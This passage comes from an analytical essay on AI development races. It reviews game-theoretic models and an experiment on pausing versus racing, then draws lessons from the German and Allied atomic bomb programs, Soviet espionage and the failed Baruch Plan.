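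In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a ban. This explains why pausing can be the best choice even when the other state races. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of two equal states pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning safely, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 12%. If the harm from a catastrophe would be great enough, that reduction of three percentage points outweighs the smaller chance of winning.

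*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. In standard theory, the risk of a serious mistake is a reason to wait, but in this model the fear of coming second outweighs it, so players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. As the previous section showed, the size of a catastrophe does not affect our decision if the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not we hold back. The decision therefore depends more on how much one side's restraint lowers the danger for everyone than on how terrible the danger is.

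A government's attitude to defeat also matters. In Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all case, a government that considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control has a cost of 0, so two equal states that both think this way will race. Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost is rising. The later section on whether AI built first by a rival would be worse covers this question.

### When each side can watch the other

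The states in that model choose only once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two companies can adjust their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, it exposes both companies to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

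Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, companies that are tied advance at the pace of safety research, and a company with a lead may wait for the other to catch up. Which pattern is stable depends on the hazard, a single number that summarizes the rate at which disaster strikes during a race.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The two dividing lines are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. They equal 0.5 and 1 when *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1.

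- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Both companies would earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the risk because the growth is worth it to them.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both patterns are stable, as in a trust game.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

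Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient companies all favor pacing. The companies in the model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep the companies from starting one. Each holds back because it knows the other would see it speed up and respond. Anna and Ben also reacted to each other, but neither had seen the other hold back first.

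### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play as competing companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

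The player who was ahead at the end won a £2 prize, but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups made the unsafe choice about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which they added later, the figure was 64%. They also expected players with a greater general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to make the unsafe choice more often, but they did not.

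The paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis, in which the clearest pattern was that players copied each other. Depending on the statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is much weaker. The effect only just reaches statistical significance in one version of the analysis, and only for rounds after both players had chosen safely. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafely.

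The game also lacked a shared catastrophe, because only a winner could suffer a setback. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each per round while two safe players earned 1 each, so apart from the setback they had little to gain from joint restraint. The experiment is some evidence that people hurry when their rivals do, but weak evidence about what governments would do when the danger threatens both of them.

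### A rival who moves in secret

The best reply in favor of racing is that restraint works only if we can tell when the rival abandons it. If the rival works in secret, we may find out too late to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a company's progress stays hidden until it releases the result, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout the delay and keep it even if the rival then goes to full speed. In the middle range of hazards, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. With the example values above, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a limit of about 0.6 units of the model's time. In that time, a company at full speed could multiply its profits by about 3.4 if its rival stood still.

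But secrecy makes no difference when the hazard is very low or very high. If it is very low, pacing fails even when each company can see everything the other does. If it is very high, pacing is stable however long the delay, because a secret lead is not worth the risk of disaster. This assumes that both companies judge the hazard correctly, since a company that underestimates it may race anyway.

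Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal work. Companies in their model can respond to what they see, which makes racing ahead in secret less tempting. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge raises the risk because teams choose a safety level only once, so seeing a close rival only shows the leader how many precautions it must drop. *Information in risky technology races* advises against relying too much on any single model, including its own.

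In practice, the strength of the racer's reply depends on whether a big project can stay hidden. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project probably could not, because it would need the very largest data centers and chips that outsiders can identify. They concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

What happens also depends on whether a modest head start would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that it would be. If AI advances through a series of levels, the leader may need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15 for a decisive advantage, and spies could steal the model long before then. But an AI that speeds up AI research might turn a short lead into a long one before anybody noticed.

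If the work can stay hidden and a small lead is decisive, neither side can safely wait for evidence about the other, and a rival who is holding back has no way to prove it.

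## The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The physicists who began work on an atomic bomb in Britain and the United States were in roughly that position. They feared that Hitler could win the war if he had the bomb first. They could not see what German laboratories were doing, and if Germany was holding back, nobody there was going to prove it to them.

### Why the fear was reasonable

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. They published the result in January 1939. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist then in Poland, found that each split also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. By February Rotblat had calculated that such a chain reaction could take less than a microsecond, fast enough to cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he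 recalled trying to forget the idea, because he thought scientists had no business making weapons. But he kept worrying that German scientists might not have the same scruples.

Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger in a letter dated August 2, 1939, which he had prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He also pointed out, as Bernstein and Cassidy note in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was the son of a senior official in the German Foreign Ministry. Einstein asked for faster experiments and regular contact between the government and the physicists, but not for a bomb program. His request was therefore closer to a precaution than to an argument that the United States had to build the bomb first.

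According to the Nuclear Museum, many believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, in which case the Americans could hardly have counted on finishing first. After Germany overran Poland in September 1939, Rotblat, who was by then working in Britain, decided that Britain needed a bomb so that it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler had one. This argument applies even if Germany builds the bomb first, but it no longer applies if Hitler has no bomb.

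### What Germany did

The German army took charge of uranium research when the war began. In August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording them. One of them, the physicist Erich Bagge, recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which Hans Geiger said that if there was the slightest chance of success, it must be done. Von Weizsäcker told Bagge that half of those present had been against it. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, includes the recordings from the days after Hiroshima.

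The explosive in a fission bomb can be uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and has to be separated from the rest. Plutonium forms from uranium in a reactor and has to be extracted chemically. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the real costs and schedules of the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb program, to estimate what Germany could have built. It concludes that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. A few plutonium bombs by 1944 were barely possible, but only if Germany had begun a large, coordinated project by about the middle of 1940.

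After beating France in 1940, Germany saw no need for a new kind of weapon. It had only a small academic program, the Uranium Club, which worked mostly on reactors. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the army decided to return the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In a February 1942 report, army officials praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but the report's technical chapters, based on 140 secret papers, contain no work on plutonium.

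In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead, at a cost of 2 billion marks. Small reactor experiments went on until the spring of 1945.

The figures below come from Popp and colleagues, except the number of German staff, which is implied by a remark the physicist Paul Harteck made at Farm Hall.

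| | Germany | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) | About $2 billion |
| People | Under 2,000 | About 125,000 at the peak in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | 13,700 kg made in the whole war | 100,000 kg in one reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Heavy water, used to slow neutrons in some reactors | 1,400 kg in the last experiment | 6,300 kg in the first heavy-water reactor |
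| First self-sustaining reactor | None | December 1942 |

The scientific gap opened later than these figures suggest. In the late spring and early summer of 1942, physicists in Leipzig and Chicago got test reactors to multiply neutrons within weeks of each other. Someone who knew of both results, but not how many factories each country was building, might reasonably have believed the timing premise.

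Historians still disagree about whether the Germans tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks it depends on what "try" means. The state never made the industrial effort, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists. They point out that nobody in the Uranium Club worked on the physics of a bomb, and that German physicists kept captured cyclotrons in Paris and Copenhagen away from the club. A cyclotron is a particle accelerator, and without a working reactor it was the only way to make enough plutonium to study. The commitment premise doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides agree that Germany never had a large bomb program.

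### What the German physicists understood

When the internees at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, Werner Heisenberg, the project's most eminent physicist, said he didn't believe a word of it. He thought the Americans might have ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why he now spoke of tons when he had once spoken of 50 kilograms.

Later that night Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, because he never believed anyone could get it pure. He then calculated a sphere with a radius of 54 centimeters, which he estimated would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy show that both his method and his arithmetic were wrong. A sphere that size would weigh 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

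Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, did the essential calculation of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need in a few days in early 1940. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb, explains that their six-page memorandum mattered because it put the amount in kilograms rather than tons, which made a bomb seem at least remotely possible. Their figure was too low, but officials could act on it. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of a similar paper in Germany the greatest obstacle to a German bomb, because without one nobody could make a sensible decision to spend large sums.

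Germany therefore held back partly because nobody there had done the calculation properly. On August 14, eight days after Hiroshima, Heisenberg outlined a proper one to his fellow internees. A correct answer in 1940 would not have given Germany the factories it needed, but it might have persuaded someone to try for plutonium while there was still time. Heisenberg's progress in those eight days is also a small example of how much a follower can learn just from hearing that something works.

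Von Weizsäcker offered a more flattering explanation on the night of the news, saying the physicists had failed because they had not wanted, on principle, to succeed. Hahn said he didn't believe it. Max von Laue, another internee, recalled in 1959 that the group had developed this version in conversation over meals, and that he had heard nobody mention an ethical point of view. Von Weizsäcker himself had suggested a bomb material to the army in 1940. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans had convinced themselves that a wartime bomb was not feasible, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical difficulties.

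### What the Allies knew, and when

Some people in Britain suspected early that Germany had no crash program to build a bomb. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of one. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring," he wrote later. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed.

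*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, describes how British intelligence came to a similar view in the summer of 1942. R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence, noticed that the Germans were publishing research they had kept secret for nearly two years. He inferred that they had pursued a bomb and given it up as impracticable. Paul Rosbaud, an informant in the German publishing world, had independently reported the same thing, and similar news came from Norway. According to this account, the British did not share what they knew with Washington, and doing so might have prevented the atomic age.

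That seems too hopeful. Klaus Fuchs, who examined a German paper for the British around late 1941, thought it had little practical value but warned that it might be meant to mislead. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, wrote that another German paper, taken at face value, suggested that the Germans were far behind. He cautioned, however, that they might be feigning ignorance. This reasoning can be used to explain away almost any reassuring document. Popp and colleagues, who found Oppenheimer's letter, agree that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such papers as proof.

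The Americans needed better evidence. In the summer of 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over all atomic intelligence and sent a mission of soldiers and scientists, called Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes the mission's slow start. The team reached Italy that December, but the physicists most likely to know anything were in Rome, behind German lines. The mission's commander, Boris Pash, had so little for the scientists to do that he sent one home.

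The breakthrough came in November 1944 at Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several nuclear physicists at the university. The captured physicists gave nothing away, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, learned more from their papers. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that he concluded the Germans had no bomb and would probably not get one any time soon. The Americans now had good evidence of this, though it had been true for at least two and a half years.

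### After the premise had failed

By then the bomb had acquired other purposes. On September 19, 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces the text, in which they also rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to seek an international agreement. Groves went further in an April 1945 memo, quoted in IEER's *Always the Target*, writing that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

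American intelligence had dismissed the possibility of a Japanese bomb, Houghton writes, because it believed that Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough physicists. After Strasbourg, then, the Allies did not think any of their enemies could build one.

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos at the beginning of 1944 and doubted almost at once that he should be there. He saw how much effort the bomb required of the Americans, whose industry was untouched by the war, and concluded that the Germans could not be close to finishing one. He stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. At a dinner in March, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes the remark as a disagreeable shock, since Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany. When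 he learned late in the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's first inference deserves more attention than it usually gets. The difficulty of a project's own work is evidence about how close a rival can be, and the rival cannot fake that evidence. It isn't conclusive, as Rotblat saw, because the rival may have found an easier way.

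John Holdren's obituary *Retrospective* called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat judged that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let somebody else decide.

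This account comes from the man who left, writing forty years later, and his colleagues might have described their reasons more generously. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it was a reason to use the bomb to win a war, and it would have been just as strong if no other country could have built one. People who had joined out of fear of Hitler needed to decide whether to accept this new reason, and many seem to have carried on without making that decision.

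Rotblat's departure did not prompt them to. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the chief conceded it was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Glover hoped that a refusal on principle would do a little to discredit such work, but a refusal can only do that if other people know about it.

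### How the premises held up

The commitment premise was false. Germany had no program to build a bomb, and by 1942 its leaders had decided against the effort a bomb would take. The timing premise was also false, since at the rate the Germans were going they would not have had a bomb during the war, as von Weizsäcker said at Farm Hall. Both premises were plausible in 1939, and for several years nobody outside Germany could have safely rejected them.

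The worse-version premise was about as strong as it can be, and even some of the Germans accepted it. Karl Wirtz, another internee, said that with a bomb "we would have obliterated London", and Hahn thanked God that they had not made one.

The no-speed-up premise mostly held where Germany was concerned, because the secret held. Asked what he had known about enemy work on uranium, Walther Gerlach, who ran the German project at the end of the war, said "Absolutely nothing", according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *What Did the Nazis Know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The exception came before the Americans stopped publishing. In June 1940 two physicists in California reported evidence that irradiated uranium turns into the long-lived element later named plutonium, and German scientists read the paper. It showed them the more practical route to a bomb, though they did little with it.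 (The Soviet Union learned a great deal more, as the next section describes.)

A Nazi bomb would have been so much worse than an Allied one that building could be the right choice even if a German bomb was unlikely. Suppose it would have been ten times as bad, and the Allies had an 80% chance of being first. By the earlier formula, building was better if the chance of a German bomb was above 28%. In 1940 or 1941 a careful person could easily have put it higher. After Strasbourg the Allies were almost certain to be first, which lowered the threshold to 10%. But the chance of a German bomb had fallen close to zero, so on this argument alone the Allies should have stopped.

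Besides building their own bomb, the Allies could attack the German program. They sent saboteurs to blow up the heavy-water plant in Norway, and several of the Farm Hall physicists thought bombers or agents would have wrecked any larger effort. But the Allies could sabotage only the plants they knew about, so sabotage could not replace the bomb project while they were so unsure of what Germany had.

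Nobody formally reconsidered the decision to build when the German threat disappeared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any American government project to build AGI have formal checkpoints, where work stops unless its leaders can make a positive case that continuing is safe. Those checkpoints concern the dangers of the technology, but a project that exists because of a rival could have similar ones for its estimate of the rival. The Manhattan Project would have been easiest to stop in the summer of 1942, when it was just being set up and British analysts already had doubts about the German program, but the evidence was then too thin to justify stopping. By the time Goudsmit had better evidence, the factories were running, and Popp and colleagues think the project's cost and momentum had already ruled out stopping.

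## The American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first atomic bomb test, and the Soviet Union replaced it as the rival in arguments for the American program. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from August 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan. No country has had a nuclear monopoly since, so this period shows what such a lead can be used for. Soviet records that later became public show how much American work sped up the Soviet program.

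### A small Soviet program

Soviet physicists took up the question of a bomb soon after the discovery of fission. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, relying on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had openly published, estimated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. The Germans never did this calculation properly. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives this account in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

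The German invasion stopped this work in June 1941. That autumn a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years. Moscow did not act on it because Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Soviet intelligence officer later wrote that Beria thought the enemy was trying to lure the country into huge spending on work with no future. News of German research then reached Stalin by another route, and in September 1942 he ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb could be made. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, doubted that it could matter in the war.

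The Soviet project was still tiny in the spring of 1945. Holloway thinks it employed about a thousand people or fewer. In May, two months before the American test, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

The Soviet leaders knew about the Allied work for nearly four years and did little about it. This gives some support to the case for research as insurance, since it shows that a rival can learn of a secret project without hurrying to match it. But the reasons were unusual, because the country was fighting for survival and the man in charge of its spies didn't trust them.

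### Stalin's crash program

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants recalled Stalin saying afterwards that the Soviet project would have to speed up, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. Holloway believes Hiroshima still came as a shock. Two weeks later, on August 20, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

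By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project in some capacity. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. The Soviet Union did this just after a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people and wrecked its western half.

This is one of the clearest failures of the no-speed-up premise. Within two weeks of the American success, the Soviet bomb program went from a laboratory project to the country's first priority, and nothing else that happened in those weeks explains the change.

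It is much less certain how long the Soviet Union would have taken if nobody else had built a bomb. Stalin expected another great war in 20 or 30 years and was investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, so he would probably have wanted an atomic bomb at some point. Holloway adds that four countries made decisions about a bomb during the Second World War, so the idea did not spread from America alone. This supports the commitment premise but not the timing premise. The Soviet Union needed four years even with unlimited funds, stolen designs and proof that a bomb would work.

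### What the Americans published and what the spies took

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth later said the aim was partly to justify the money spent, but mostly to show how much the bomb had changed the world. General Groves had the text vetted to ensure it contained nothing that a well-equipped laboratory couldn't work out for itself in a year or two.

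The historian Michael Gordin, speaking at the Carnegie Council (2010), said that most of what the Soviet project needed was public, including how many plants to build, the order of the processes, and what the factory workers had to know. Soviet officials translated the Smyth Report, distributed it widely, and compared its editions carefully. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian text included a sentence the Americans had cut from their own second edition, about a problem that had nearly stopped their plutonium reactors.

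Spies supplied about a thousand more pages, mainly from Los Alamos. The most important fact in them was that a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives surround the plutonium and squeeze it from all sides at once. The simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, doesn't work with plutonium because plutonium gives off stray neutrons that would start the chain reaction too early. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, and Ted Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he decided to spy, both reported this to Moscow. Soviet scientists could not have found it out for themselves yet, because they had no plutonium to test.

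Gordin and Holloway disagree about how much else the two men gave away. Gordin says they conveyed the basic idea of implosion without scales or formulas, while Holloway says that Fuchs sent a fairly detailed description, with a sketch of the bomb and its important dimensions. Holloway's account fits better with what Khariton, the chief designer, told him. Under pressure to finish quickly, Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb for the first Soviet bomb, though the copy was probably not exact.

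The full extent of the spying is still not settled. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that two American historians had identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer. The historians were still waiting for files that would show exactly what work he had done.

### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program range from at most one year to about three. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* on Papers Past. Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets would have had a bomb without any intelligence, a delay of two or three years. A Russian article reposted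 on Libmonster reports that some scientists thought the gain was a year at most.

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Dean was talking about one man's spying, whereas Holloway's date assumes there were no spies at all. The two can't be compared directly, because the spies passed on some of the same information. If Fuchs had kept quiet, Moscow would still have learned from Hall that a plutonium bomb needs implosion, much as Glover's laboratory would have hired another scientist.

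Another reason is that different parts of a bomb project run at the same time, so saving time on one part may not finish the bomb sooner. Suppose a country needs 48 months to make its plutonium and, over the same period, 60 months to design the bomb. A spy delivers drawings that cut the design work to 30 months. The bomb is now ready after 48 months instead of 60, so the country gains 12 months, although the drawings shortened the design work by 30.

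Getting uranium was the slowest part of the Soviet project. In August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where enough of it would come from, and Groves had gained control of 97% of the world's known deposits. A Soviet team searching Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Some people credit all the spies together with saving about as much time. The rest of the fuel came mainly from ore that prospectors found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. Later a fault shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the Soviet project was well behind schedule when its first test astonished Washington in 1949.

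The Soviet scientists also redid the American work, which Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, considers the main obstacle to any estimate. Replying to a reader of his essay *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), he adds that making the explosive material is most of the labor of building a bomb, and that the Soviet Union had to work out most of that for itself. Kurchatov often presented the stolen results as his own hunches for his colleagues to check, and they came to admire his intuition.

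Some of those who gave estimates also had reputations to protect. Soviet intelligence veterans claimed much of the credit for the bomb once they could talk about it, which the physicists resented. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that spies rather than scientists had made the bomb.

Holloway's estimate of two or three years seems the most reasonable. It is supported by his interview, in which he says the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If Soviet scientists had known nothing of implosion, they could have built a bomb with the simple gun design as soon as they had enough of this uranium, at about the date he suggests.

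None of these figures measures everything the American project did for the Soviet one, because they all assume that the United States still bombed Hiroshima and that Stalin still issued his decree in response. A CIA study of the agency's failure to foresee the Soviet test mentions spies, published information and German scientists, but calls the certainty that a bomb would work an "incalculable advantage". A country that uses such a weapon reveals that it works, even if the designs stay secret.

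### Two plans for giving up the bomb

In early 1946 the American government tried to work out how the world might do without atomic weapons. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee on the subject, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal wrote most of the committee's report. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading physicist.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, argued that inspection would be difficult because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If every country ran such plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with them. The board therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant run by a government would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority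 would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its soil, other countries would have plants on theirs and time to respond before the first bombs were ready.

The report proposed no punishments. Its plan was designed to reveal cheating early and limit what a cheat could gain, the two things that made an agreement worth trying in the earlier calculation.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but made two changes before he spoke on June 14, 1946. He insisted that violators be punished and that no country be able to veto the punishment. He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was working, whereas the report had left the timing open.

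Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a counterproposal. According to an American government summary kept by ICAAD, it would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required all stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | National governments |
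| When the American bombs go | At a stage to be agreed | Last, once controls work | Within three months |
| What happens to a violator | Other countries have early warning | Punishment, with no veto | The Security Council decides, with a veto |

The order of the steps determined who would bear the risk if the agreement broke down halfway, and each government proposed an order that put the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and uranium mines to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans had then backed out, they would have kept their monopoly and learned the locations of Soviet targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to see what was going on inside the Soviet Union, which could have cheated and caught up in secret.

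The Soviet Union made some concessions on inspection. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained in October that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. On November 7 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Molotov placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), using documents from Stalin's personal files.

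The Commission approved Baruch's plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes the vote as a historic agreement but predicts that Gromyko will oppose the loss of the veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union could block the plan there, and it never came into force.

### Why the talks failed

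One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. He had ordered the crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, and nothing in his cables to Molotov suggests that he meant to trade it away. According to the Wilson Center article, Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would certainly have gone on to build a bomb. Holloway began his research thinking that an early approach to Stalin might have led to cooperation, but he changed his mind after reading the documents.

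But Gromyko immediately added that Stalin understood very well that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin refused for that reason, he was partly responding to the Americans, and different terms might have mattered.

The case against the American terms rests on Washington's reluctance to change them. The history of the talks on the Energy Department's OSTI site reports that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or on the order of the steps. They feared the Soviet army in Europe as American troops were going home, and they would not surrender the bomb without proper controls. Time's *The Inflexibles*, written during the talks, describes Baruch treating the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage. He made his first concession only after he demanded an immediate vote and found most of the Commission's twelve members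 against him.

Others blame mistrust on both sides. Truman's advisers had recommended telling Stalin about the bomb before using it, and saying that the two countries would have to discuss its future. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had an unusually powerful weapon. Between Hiroshima and the opening of the talks in June 1946, the two governments discussed how to set up the UN commission, but not what the bomb meant for the two countries. Holloway doubts that frankness would have stopped the Soviet program, but he thinks it might have left relations less poisoned.

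Stalin's refusal is the best supported of the three explanations, because the Soviet crash program was already under way and he never let the talks slow it. The American terms also made it easy for him to refuse. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks, so it gave up nothing by making the offer, and a Soviet leader who suspected a trick could learn nothing about American intentions from it. A more generous offer would probably have failed too, but Stalin's response to it would have been better evidence of what he wanted.

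The United States also missed a chance to disarm while its stockpile was small enough to make verification easier. Goldschmidt, a former director at the French atomic energy commission, puts the stockpile at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948. He argues that with so few, the Americans could not have hidden a significant number even if they had wanted to. Checking that a country has destroyed all its bombs is much harder once it has thousands.

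### Bargaining with a handful of bombs

Some American officials expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, thought it could put political pressure on Moscow, and others spoke of it as a "master card" in the talks over Eastern Europe. But nobody in Washington worked out how to use it as leverage. The Soviet Union kept control of Poland and its neighbors, and in February 1948 the communists took over Czechoslovakia.

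Stalin had expected this pressure. While his scientists worked, he wanted his diplomats to show that the American bomb did not frighten them. He scolded Molotov for being soft on the British and Americans, because he thought that if they believed they could intimidate the Soviet Union, they would keep doing it. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

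He also had some idea of how weak the threat was. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and the Soviet leaders knew from Fuchs that there were only a handful. (The usual figures are two for the end of 1945 and well over a hundred for 1949.) These were bombs like the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and a few dozen could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union. Holloway mentions a later study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which concluded that even the thousand or so fission bombs the Americans had in 1953 would not have won them a war against the Soviet Union.

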